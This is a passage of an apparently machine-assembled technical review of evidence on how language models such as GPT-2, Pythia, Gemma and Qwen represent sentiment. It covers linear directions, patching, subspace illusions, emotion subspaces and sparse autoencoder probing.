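I don't think this counts heavily against a sentiment direction. The space they removed holds only about half of it, and to match the size of the disturbance they removed only part of the component in that space, roughly 40% in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. I would expect such a partial removal to cause a small loss even if the model depended on the direction. The objection to the control still applies, because Tigges and colleagues report no such matching for the random directions in their ablations, so part of the gap between 38 points and less than 1 could come from the size of the change rather than its content. Their patching results are harder to explain this way, because patching moved the answer towards the opposite polarity instead of only degrading it.

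## The case that the direction is only part of the representation

Even with the best of the five methods, patching along the sentiment direction reversed only about half of Pythia-1.4b's answers on SST phrases. A sceptic could accept all the evidence for the direction and still argue that it summarises something with more dimensions, much as an overall score summarises a set of exam results.

### A universal direction or an average of several

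Tigges and colleagues raise this doubt themselves: their direction may not be universal but only the first principal component, or best-fitting line, of several directions, each used for a different task. Suppose, for illustration, that a model used these three sentiment directions:

- film reviews: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- characters' moods: (0.8, −0.3, 0.52)
- restaurant reviews: (0.8, −0.3, −0.52)

Any two of the three task directions have a cosine similarity of 0.46, an angle of about 63 degrees, so they clearly differ. But each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their first principal component, c = (1, 0, 0). A researcher who took c to be the sentiment direction would find that it separates positive from negative text on all three tasks.

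The shortfall would appear in patching. Suppose the polarity of film reviews varies along (0.8, 0.6, 0) and later layers read it along the same direction. Then only 0.8 of the difference between a positive and a negative review lies along c, and later layers respond to a change along c with only 0.8 of their full strength. A patch along c therefore has 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the full effect. If c summarizes several directions, patching along it would work on every kind of text but have somewhat less than the full effect.

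Tigges and colleagues suspect that their direction could be split into more specific sentiment features. Their test with extra DAS dimensions was inconclusive. The extra dimensions helped on toy film reviews but not on mood stories, which could be due to overfitting or to a second direction that the model uses only for films. A film-specific direction should also have helped on SST, but the extra dimensions didn't help there. This is evidence against a second film direction, or at least one that a search on single adjectives in a fixed sentence could find.

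### Patching the GPT-2 circuit

A more direct test compares patching along only the sentiment direction with patching along all directions. Tigges and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes the toy film reviews and identified a circuit of nine attention heads. A circuit is a small set of components that produces most of a model's performance on a task. The researchers patched this circuit both ways at the adjective and the verb.

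| Patch | Outputs flipped | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction only | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| All directions | 97% | 75% |

The flipped outputs make the gap look larger than it is. An average drop of 54.8% is just past the 50% at which the prediction changes, so a slightly larger drop flips many more outputs. Measured by the logit difference, the direction accounts for 54.8/75, or 73%, of the full effect. This supports the conclusion of Tigges and colleagues that the direction is responsible for most of what the circuit does.

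The missing 27% might be further dimensions of sentiment, but one alternative explanation is a slightly wrong estimate of the direction. By the arithmetic in the example above, patching along a line at an angle θ to the true direction has cos²θ of the full effect, which is 0.73 when θ is about 31 degrees. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the DAS and logistic regression directions are 29 degrees apart. An error about as large as that disagreement could therefore produce the whole gap, even if sentiment had exactly one dimension.

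Patching all directions also changes more than polarity, because replacing the vector for "incredible" with the vector for "horrible" replaces everything the model represents about the word. For instance, GPT-2 may have learned that "horrible" and "awful" tend to occur in the same texts, and this association could raise the score of "awful" without a general representation of sentiment. Swapping only the remainder, meaning everything except the sentiment direction, between two positive words would help estimate how much such associations matter. If this moved the output as much as swapping the remainder between a positive and a negative word, the remainder would probably contain little polarity.

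The test therefore shows that one estimated direction does not carry the circuit's whole effect. This is consistent with a richer representation but isn't much evidence for one. Tigges and colleagues say they probably missed some of the circuitry. Sentiment may be spread over several components, and some components may compensate when an experimenter alters others.

### The subspace illusion

The patching results may also mislead, because a patch can change the output along a direction the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and explain it with two kinds of direction. A disconnected direction varies with the property of interest, but no later part of the model uses it. A dormant direction would affect the output if it changed, but it has the same value on every relevant input.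 Patching either one alone has no effect, but patching a direction halfway between them can make that direction appear to control the property.

A model component could have two numbers in its activation. The first varies with polarity, but later layers don't use it. The second is always zero, and later layers add it to the score for positive answers.

- Positive text: h′ = (1, 0)
- Negative text: h = (−1, 0)

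Patching the first number from the positive text into the negative one gives (1, 0), and the output does not change because later layers ignore that number. Patching the second replaces zero with zero. Now patch along s = (0.71, 0.71), which is halfway between the two. The positive text has a value of 0.71 along s and the negative text has −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 times s:

h_patched = (−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1)

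The second number is now 1, and the score for positive answers rises as if the text had become positive, although this component had no influence on the answer before the patch. The patch took a difference in the number that later layers do not use and moved part of it into the number that they do use. Replacing the whole vector with (1, 0) would have had no effect. Comparing the two patches can therefore reveal the problem, because patching part of an activation should not have a much larger effect than patching all of it.

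Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream at the last token, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then split each direction into a part that the next relevant components read and a part that does not affect them.

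| Patch | Effect in the MLP | Effect in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part that is read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The part that is ignored | 0% | 13.9% |

The percentages show how much the logit difference between the two names fell, with 100% meaning it fell to zero. In the MLP, the DAS direction reduced the difference by almost half, although replacing the entire activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when its ignored part was removed. In the residual stream, the direction worked about as well without its ignored part.

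The MLP's 3,072 internal numbers pass through a matrix that outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output or on later layers. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, where a patch could make the model give Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the result in the names task, because they tested the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

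Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argue that the cases found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The disagreement is partly about whether one can say which direction a model "really" uses. In the two-number example, the activation can also be described by its values along s and the perpendicular direction (0.71, −0.71). Both values then vary with polarity, and their effects on the output cancel exactly. Under this description, s does carry polarity to the output, and the patch only breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in a toy network, where rotating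 the coordinates can turn an illusory direction into a faithful one. They consider the cancelling description implausible for real models, because nearly every MLP between two components that share information would need to contain a pair of directions that cancel in this way.

### Does the illusion affect the sentiment results?

The sentiment directions lie in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. Every component adds its output to the stream, so no earlier component at the same token can bypass a patch there. They also found no direction in the stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small that all later components ignore. The argument is weaker for sentiment because, by the middle layers, attention may already have copied an adjective's polarity to later tokens, in which case the vector at the adjective is no longer the only route to the output.

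The objection applies mainly to DAS, one of the five methods for finding a direction. The other four don't use the model's output, so nothing in them favors including a dormant direction. In the two-number example, mean difference, k-means, PCA and logistic regression would all return (1, 0), and patching along it would do nothing. Only DAS would return the tilted direction. The illusion therefore can't easily explain why the k-means direction reversed almost three quarters of the toy predictions in Pythia-1.4b. It could explain part of DAS's much larger lead over the simpler methods on SST.

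It could also affect the ablation results, which all used DAS directions. Replacing the component along s with its average over the two texts, which is zero, changes the negative text to (−0.5, 0.5) and the positive text to (0.5, −0.5). This pushes both answers the wrong way, so accuracy could fall even though the component had no effect before the edit. Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 XL, where a closely related edit lost almost all its effect once they removed the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero.

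A high cosine between DAS and the other methods doesn't rule this out. The tilted direction in the example has a cosine of 0.71 with the mean difference, and in the first layer of GPT-2 small the DAS direction had cosines of 0.73 to 0.87 with the other four. Comparing interventions on the direction with interventions on the whole vector is more informative. In Pythia-2.8b, replacing the entire vector at each comma reduced accuracy about as much as removing the DAS direction alone. If the direction had worked only by activating a dormant pathway, replacing the whole vector should have reduced accuracy much less. The GPT-2 circuit test is also reassuring, since patching all directions had a larger effect than patching one. Neither comparison excludes a small illusory contribution or covers the patching results on SST.

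Tigges and colleagues knew of the problem. Nanda is an author of both studies, and the sentiment study cites an early version of the argument as a reason for caution about DAS. It also uses simpler methods, such as logistic regression, as a check.

### Emotion subspaces

Research on emotions provides more recent evidence for a richer representation. Joy and gratitude are both positive, and anger and fear are both negative, so a model that distinguishes all four must represent more than polarity. *Emotions Where Art Thou* rewrote sentences to express different emotions and applied singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to the hidden states of language models. A small number of directions, some of which were interpretable, captured the emotional differences. The structure was stable across layers and carried over to eight real-world emotion datasets in five languages. Steering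 could also change the emotion that a model detected in a text while preserving the text's meaning.

A space like this can contain a single polarity axis. Here is a made-up version with three dimensions:

- joy: (1, 0.5, 0)
- gratitude: (1, −0.5, 0)
- anger: (−1, 0, 0.5)
- fear: (−1, 0, −0.5)

The first number is polarity, the second distinguishes joy from gratitude, and the third distinguishes anger from fear. Subtracting the average of the negative emotions from the average of the positive ones cancels the second and third numbers and leaves (2, 0, 0), which lies on the polarity axis. So a model can have several emotion dimensions and still have a single direction for polarity. Evidence that the model also uses the other dimensions to classify a text as positive would count against a single direction.

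Khan and colleagues measured how much the two overlap in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. They took 7,417 texts from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with emotions, and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each text. Each of the eight emotion vectors was the average for one emotion minus the average of the other seven. They chose layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 18 of the larger by how well the vectors recognised emotions, without using sentiment labels.

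They then built a polarity direction by subtracting the average of the four negative emotion vectors (sadness, anger, fear and disgust) from the average of the four positive ones (joy, love, excitement and gratitude). They compared it with the two sentiment directions from their steering experiments, one derived from labelled SST-2 film reviews and the other from labelled tweets.

At first the two directions hardly matched, with cosines between 0.04 and 0.23. The main cause was probably a single direction that explained more than 99% of the variation among emotionally neutral texts in both models. Even a slight difference between the emotion averages along such a direction can dominate the result. When Khan and colleagues removed this direction from the emotion vectors, the cosines rose to between 0.55 and 0.72. They also measured coverage, the share of the labelled sentiment direction's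 squared length that lies within the emotion space. This space has seven dimensions because the eight emotion vectors sum to zero.

| Model and sentiment data | Cosine before removal | Cosine after removal | Coverage after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, film reviews | 0.041 | 0.599 | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, film reviews | 0.232 | 0.551 | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, tweets | 0.076 | 0.717 | 66.9% |
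| Qwen2.5-3B, tweets | 0.166 | 0.664 | 62.9% |

Random seven-dimensional spaces covered about 1% of the sentiment direction or less. The squared cosine between the sentiment direction and the polarity axis gives the share of the direction that lies along that axis. For film reviews in the smaller model, this share is 0.599², or 36%, while the whole emotion space covers 50%. In all four cases, the polarity axis accounts for 70% to 77% of the overlap and the other six dimensions for the rest, so what sentiment and emotion share in these models is mostly one-dimensional.

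Between a third and three fifths of the sentiment direction lies outside the emotion space. Some of this may be noise or topic, since positive and negative reviews can differ on average in more than sentiment. But steering with the emotion-based direction had 93% to 99% of the effect of steering with the labelled direction on tweets, and only 52% to 67% on film reviews, which suggests that some of what lies outside the emotion space matters.

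Linear probes showed a similar difference. On tweets, probes that used only a text's scores on the eight emotion vectors came within about 3 points of the accuracy of probes on the full residual stream. On film reviews, they fell short by 7 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. A tweet often expresses how its author feels, while a review can call a plot thin or a performance precise without expressing much emotion. These results are the best evidence here that a general polarity axis leaves out something specific to a task. However, they come from two models of one family, and the emotion vectors come from social media, which may favour tweets.

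Polarity might also be one-dimensional but curved. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) studied a method that scores a text by projecting its embedding, a single vector for the whole text, onto a sentiment direction. They found that the method is portable and captures general patterns, but the assumption of linearity is only approximate. Suppose five texts, ranging from very negative to very positive, lie along an arc at (−1, 0), (−0.7, 0.7), (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 0). The first coordinate still separates positive from negative perfectly, but it rises by 0.7 from neutral to positive and by only 0.3 from positive to very positive, so it understates differences at the extremes. The second coordinate is highest for the neutral text and lowest for the most emotionally charged ones, so the apparent bend could also be a second axis for emotional charge.

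## The case that sparse dictionaries recover sentiment

The sentiment directions in GPT-2 and Pythia all came from texts that someone had chosen for their sentiment, even when the method used no labels. A sparse autoencoder learns from ordinary text that nobody selected for sentiment. If its dictionary still contains a sentiment feature, that is better evidence that sentiment is one of the features from which the model builds its activations.

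### Why a dictionary should contain sentiment

Cunningham and colleagues start from the linear representation hypothesis and superposition, and aim for a dictionary in which every feature direction has a close match. They cite theoretical and experimental work in which training with an L1 penalty recovered the directions that generated the data. So if sentiment is one of the model's feature directions, the dictionary should contain it, as one latent for positive text and another for negative text.

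A dictionary can cover the same texts with fewer latents if it represents sentiment separately from topic. Suppose texts cover 100 topics, and each text either praises or complains. A dictionary with a latent for every combination needs 200 latents, but one that keeps topic and polarity separate needs only 102. However, the L1 penalty can be lower for combined latents. If topic and polarity are perpendicular vectors of length one, a combined latent can reproduce their sum with an activation of 1.41, while two separate latents need 1 each, or 2 in total. The argument for separate latents is therefore strongest when latents are scarce, and even then it doesn't guarantee a clean sentiment latent.

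Sentiment is also common, which should make it easier to recover. In experiments on a much larger model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be before it has a latent for that concept. Ordinary writing is full of praise and complaint, so a small dictionary should be enough for sentiment.

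Supporters also expect a dictionary to reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label. Cunningham and colleagues found several latents that fire on apostrophes. One mostly raises the score of a following "s", as in "let's". Another fires in words like "we'll", and a third in words like "don't". A researcher who trained a probe on text labelled for apostrophes would have found one direction and missed the difference. Similarly, a dictionary might have one latent for praise of films and another for a character's good mood. Finding such latents would help test the suspicion of Tigges and colleagues that their single direction is an average of several.

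Dictionary training ignores the model's output, so Bricken and colleagues can use effects on the output as an independent check. They want to be able to describe the texts that activate a latent, they want changing the latent to have the effect this description suggests, and they want the latents together to explain a significant part of what the layer does. A latent for positive sentiment should therefore activate on praise, and increasing it should make words like "great" more likely. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of such features or whether features are just a convenient description.

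### The founding studies

Cunningham and colleagues mainly measured whether people could interpret the latents. For each latent, a language model read text samples that activated the latent and wrote a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". The language model then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other text, and the latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so some descriptions were useless and others fairly good. On average, the latents scored higher than single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by PCA and independent component analysis (ICA).

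This advantage shrank in later layers. The latents were about level with ICA by layer 4 and hardly better than the alternatives in the final layer. This matters for sentiment because patching along the sentiment direction works best near the middle of a model, well after the first layers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the scoring may partly explain the drop, since latents in later layers may be more complex and are often best explained by their effect on the output, which the language model writing the descriptions wasn't given.

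They also tested whether the latents matter to the model's behavior, using sentences like "Alice gave a snack to", where Pythia-410M has to supply the right name. They ran the model on a sentence with a different name, recorded the latents' activations, and patched some of them into the original sentence:

h_patched = h + (z′₁ − z₁)d₁ + (z′₂ − z₂)d₂ + …

Here z and z′ are a latent's activations in the original and altered sentences, and d is its decoder vector. This resembles directional patching but uses several directions chosen from the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues counted how many latents they had to patch before the predictions came close to those for the altered sentence. They needed fewer than with PCA directions or with a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty. But the sparser dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately and could not bring the predictions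 as close, however many latents the researchers patched.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the experiment on names, and the latents they examined most closely fire on apostrophes, periods, the word "the", newlines and parentheses. Their results support the method in Pythia but don't show a sentiment latent there. The experiment would suit sentiment well, since one could swap latents between a positive review and a negative one and count how many it takes to reverse the predicted sentiment.

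Bricken and colleagues looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents for their one-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues, from the same team at Anthropic, later explained that this work had focused on latents that correspond to a definite set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. For these latents, a researcher can calculate how much more likely the tokens become when the latent is active. Sentiment has no such set of tokens. Whether "cold" is positive depends on whether it describes a beer or a meal, and in Pythia-2.8b even a comma can carry sentiment.

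A one-layer model is also a poor place to look for that kind of sentiment. It can have latents for positive and negative words, but a model needs at least two attention layers to collect polarity at a comma and read it later.

### Sarcasm in a larger model

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

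The sarcasm latent is the closest to sentiment of the abstract latents they highlight. It captures a distinction that the toy film reviews of Tigges and colleagues could not have revealed, which is the kind of result supporters hope for. But a sarcasm latent does not by itself represent polarity, and a model needs to represent both the sarcasm and the negative verdict in a remark like "Oh, wonderful, another sequel."

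An appropriate label isn't enough to show that a latent represents the sentiment of a text. Templeton and colleagues found that their latents respond both to instances of a concept and to abstract discussion of it. A latent for negative reviews might respond to "I hated this film" and also to a neutral article about how critics write bad reviews. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the text that activated some latents matched their labels. They also changed the latents' activations and observed the effect on the output of the model being studied. A sentiment latent would need both checks, and the rated texts would need to include neutral discussions of sentiment.

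Failing to find a sentiment latent would also prove little, because Templeton and colleagues describe their set of latents as incomplete. About 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves around 12 million latents in use.

### How sparse probing works

Reading through millions of latents for one that looks like sentiment is slow, and it invites wishful interpretation. Sparse probing replaces it with a search that uses labelled texts. In outline, it has four steps:

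1. Run each text through the model and the SAE, and combine the activations at its tokens into one number per latent. One can take their mean, sum or maximum, or use only the last token.
2. On the training texts, calculate each latent's average for positive texts and its average for negative ones. Rank the latents by the absolute difference.
3. Keep the k highest-ranked latents and fit a logistic regression to them.
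4. Measure the accuracy of the regression on held-out texts.

Here is a made-up dictionary with four latents:

| Latent fires on | Average, positive reviews | Average, negative reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Complaint | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Horror films | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cinema | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

With k = 1 the classifier uses only the latent for praise. With k = 2 it can also use the latent for complaint, and with k = 3 the latent for horror. The labels determine which latents the classifier uses but can't change what those latents respond to, because the SAE is already trained. An ordinary linear probe, by contrast, can learn whatever direction fits the labels.

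One latent can cover only half of the sentiment axis, but it could still score high at k = 1 on this dataset. The praise latent alone could classify the reviews well, because every review that lacks praise is negative. On a dataset that included neutral texts, it would confuse them with negative ones. Comparing k = 1 with k = 2 is therefore especially interesting for sentiment, since covering both halves takes at least two latents.

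### What a probe on all latents can show

The usual benchmark for this kind of test is SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), whose eight classification tasks include the sentiment of Amazon reviews. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), Yin, Townsend and colleagues used the eight tasks to check a 16,384-latent SAE for Pythia-160M, with about 160 latents active on an average token. They fitted the regression to every latent, without the ranking step, and it classified 91.40% of the held-out Amazon reviews correctly.

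So a linear classifier can still recover polarity from the latents of a small Pythia model. Yin and colleagues also trained a version of the SAE with a more flexible activation function. It reconstructed activations more accurately but scored the same 91.40% on sentiment. They compared two SAEs with each other, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy either loses relative to the raw activations.

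The average over the eight tasks was higher, at 93.69%, because it includes easier tasks such as identifying the language of a text, on which the SAE scored 99.96%. Sentiment had the third-lowest score of the eight, and an average of this kind doesn't show how well the SAE does on sentiment specifically.

High accuracy from all the latents together is also weak evidence that any of them represents sentiment. Take any linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, with weights w and offset b. Since the reconstruction is a sum of decoder vectors d, weighted by the activation values z, the probe's output is

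w·ĥ + b = (w·d₁)z₁ + (w·d₂)z₂ + … + constant

This is a linear probe on the latents, in which each latent has the weight w·d, so a probe on all the latents can do anything that a probe on the reconstruction can. Suppose the SAE splits polarity into 500 tiny pieces, each in a different latent. The full probe can add them up and classify texts perfectly, while a probe on one latent (k = 1) uses only one piece and does little better than chance. A high score from the full probe therefore shows only that the information survives, and a high score at small k is needed to show that it is concentrated in a few latents.

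### Small k and the problem of word detectors

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, ran the small-k version of the test on Google's Gemma 3-4B but left out the review datasets. Their four tasks concern news topics, encyclopedia categories, the languages of parliamentary texts and the occupations of people in short biographies. They compared an SAE of 16,384 latents with a dictionary of 16,000 concepts that needed no training. They built this dictionary from the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores, by grouping tokens whose entries in that matrix have matching signs. Each concept detects a group of related tokens.

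| k | SAE accuracy | Untrained dictionary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 93.6% |
| 50 | 94.4% | 94.6% |

A single SAE latent gave 89% accuracy on average, and going from 5 latents to 50 added almost nothing. This shows that SAEs can concentrate a property of a whole document in a few latents. The same may not hold for sentiment, because nearly every sentence in a news story about football indicates the topic, while a reviewer may give a verdict only once.

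The untrained dictionary came within two points at k = 5, even though none of its entries represents anything like "a story about sport". Evidently, a few groups of related words can identify many kinds of document. Similarly, a latent for "superb", "excellent" and "brilliant" could classify many reviews correctly without representing the polarity of a text, and it would also fire on "far from brilliant". A small-k score for sentiment would therefore be stronger evidence if it clearly beat the score of a set of word detectors. In Nalagatla and colleagues' results, the SAE clearly leads at k = 1, by about five points, but only in some layers. In layer 19, both dictionaries were about 80% accurate at k = 1.

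### SAE features as classifiers

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested whether SAE latents make better classifiers than the activations they came from. They used SAEs that Google had released for three Gemma 2 models. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens of a text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting ones and zeros. This classifier beat a probe on the model's own activations in most tasks, and it also beat a classifier based on word counts. The second result is encouraging given the word-detector problem, because it suggests that the latents carry more than a list of the words in a text.

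However, none of the tasks was sentiment classification. They included detecting attempts to get a model to break its rules, sorting bank customers' questions, and identifying toxic language. One task, classifying tweets by the writer's position on abortion, comes close, but an angry tweet can take either position.

Toxicity is probably the best stand-in, since toxic messages are usually negative. Gallifant and colleagues tested it in five languages and scored the classifiers by macro F1, a measure that gives the toxic and harmless classes equal weight. For Gemma 2 9B, the SAE latents and the raw activations were nearly level:

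| Layer | All SAE latents | Raw activations | Ten best latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.76 |
| 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.79 |

The last column shows that ten latents did nearly as well as the whole dictionary in the first two layers and better in the third. Using 50 latents gave the same results to two decimal places. So an SAE can concentrate a property related to sentiment in a handful of latents.

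In Gallifant and colleagues' overall comparison with raw activations, the SAE classifier used every token of a text, while the probe on raw activations used only the last. Part of the SAE's advantage may therefore come from using the whole text rather than from its features. Testing this would require combining the tokens in the same way for both.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, did vary how they combined tokens, and they included sentiment. To find the best way to monitor a model using its activations, the two OpenAI researchers compared probes on GPT-4o's residual stream with probes on an SAE of about half a million latents. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions, and classifying about 10,000 Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative.

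They found that the best method was to add a question about the text to the prompt and probe the model's activations at the end of the prompt. When the extra computation this requires for each text is too much, they recommend SAE latents over raw activations, taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. By contrast, a probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues earlier in 2025 found little benefit from SAEs.

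The exception was sentiment, where the SAE probe did worse than a probe on the raw last-token activations when there were few training examples. Tillman and Mossing suggest that most of the information about sentiment is at the last token and that the other tokens mainly add noise. Taking the maximum across tokens also seems poorly suited to sentiment. One insult anywhere in a message can make it harassment, so the highest value is informative there. But in "The effects are wonderful and the cast is charming, but the film is a bore", the highest value of a latent for praise comes from "wonderful", although the verdict comes later.

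When Tillman and Mossing used the SAE only at the last token, its performance on sentiment improved. A further variant was competitive with the probe on raw activations, and they conclude that the weak result came from taking the maximum, not from the SAE itself. But this variant used pre-activations, the encoder's outputs before the SAE sets most of them to zero. These are a linear function of the residual stream, so a linear probe on them is also a linear probe on the residual stream, restricted to the encoder directions that the researchers kept. The variant's result shows that GPT-4o holds sentiment in a form that a linear probe can read, which was already likely. It doesn't show that sentiment is still readable when only about 64 latents remain active at a token, and Tillman and Mossing note that setting the others to zero destroys some information.

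Their probes also kept 1,000 latents in the main comparisons, far too many to show that polarity is concentrated in a few. The probes would still work if polarity were spread over hundreds of latents. When training data was plentiful, they found that ten latents were enough to detect harassment about as well.

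## The case that sparse dictionaries lose or scatter sentiment

A sparse dictionary can lose polarity when it compresses an activation into a few latents, or it can keep polarity but spread it over so many latents that no single one represents sentiment. Critics have evidence for both failures, though most of it comes from concepts other than sentiment. The main exception is an early experiment on two small Pythia models.

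### A direct test in Pythia

In *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, Annah (2023) tested whether SAE latents are better inputs for a classifier than the activations they come from. Annah used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with SAEs that other researchers had trained on the models' residual streams. Each prompt contained a short IMDB review and a question about whether it was positive or negative, and ended with "The review is". Annah trained one logistic regression on the residual stream at the last token and another on the latents' activations at the same token.

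The classifier that used latents did consistently worse on held-out reviews. The gap was about as large on the training reviews, so overfitting to a long list of latents can't explain it.

Annah also measured the cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstructions. It was 0.92 to 0.94 in the three layers tested in Pythia-70M, but varied much more in Pythia-410M. The last column below, calculated from the cosines, gives the approximate share of an activation's squared length that is perpendicular to its reconstruction.

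| Layer of Pythia-410M | Cosine with reconstruction | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.890 | 21% |
| 6 | 0.852 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.804 | 35% |
| 14 | 0.859 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.946 | 11% |
| 23 | 0.863 | 25% |

The size of the errors surprised Annah, but Logan Riggs, one of Cunningham's co-authors, confirmed that the squared errors matched his team's own. The reconstruction is worst near the middle of the model, where patching along the sentiment direction works best. Since squared error gives no special weight to polarity, some of the polarity information could well be in the missing third. But the latents also did worse in Pythia-70M, where the reconstructions were better, so there must be another cause.

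### Only two active latents

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who later co-wrote several studies of SAEs, found that cause when he tried out Annah's code. With only about 1,000 reviews and a very wide dictionary, a logistic regression should have fitted its training data almost perfectly, but in the early layers it didn't. In the layer 2 SAE, the same two latents were active for every review and no others were active for any, so the classifier had only two nonzero inputs per review.

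Those two numbers still vary from review to review, but with two active latents, a linear classifier can use only directions in the plane of their encoder vectors. In a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, a random plane contains on average 2/1,024, or 0.2%, of the squared length of any given direction. The SAE learned its plane by training to reconstruct general text, so the plane wasn't random, but Rajamanoharan points out that film reviews in a fixed prompt are not typical of that text.

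The prompt probably made this worse. Every input ended with the same words, and in an early layer the vector at the last token mostly represents that token and its neighbours. Two latents that respond to those words could therefore reconstruct most of the vector while leaving out whatever little information the model had already carried over from the review.

The result is poor evidence against a linear representation of sentiment. A linear classifier on the raw activations did better with the same reviews at the same token, so polarity was linearly readable there. The result does count against the dictionary because, as Rajamanoharan notes, one sentiment latent among the two active ones would have been enough. He concludes that an SAE with so few active latents must be extremely accurate to be useful on a narrow set of texts.

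In the last layers, hundreds of latents were active somewhere in the dataset. Rajamanoharan thinks this preserved enough of the original structure to recover sentiment even if no latent represented it. But the active latents still did not outnumber the roughly 1,000 dimensions of the original vector. In practice the SAE projects each input onto fewer dimensions, which ReLU selects, whereas Annah had hoped that a wide dictionary would spread the reviews out and make them easier to separate.

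Annah suggested training an SAE on a lot of sentiment data instead. That might produce sentiment latents, but it would give up the main attraction of a dictionary, which is that nobody selects the training text for sentiment. It may also be unnecessary, because Yin and colleagues found that an SAE for a small Pythia model can preserve polarity in Amazon reviews, though their results aren't directly comparable with Annah's.

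### A comparison on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a larger study, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with better dictionaries. They used 113 binary classification tasks, including SST-2, another set of film reviews and Amazon reviews. They worked mainly on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE classifiers were sparse probes on 16 or 128 latents at the last token. They compared these with methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network.

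They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might keep a classifier from fitting noise.

| Condition | What they varied | Result with SAE probes |
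|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts unlike the training texts, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

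In the first three conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the highest validation AUC for each task and measured it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Under standard conditions, an SAE probe had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. In the last two conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

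In the covariate shift tests, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts. The latent doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. The k-means direction in Pythia-1.4b, by contrast, gave sensible readings on French text. A latent for English praise could score very well on IMDB and still be much narrower than the direction the model uses.

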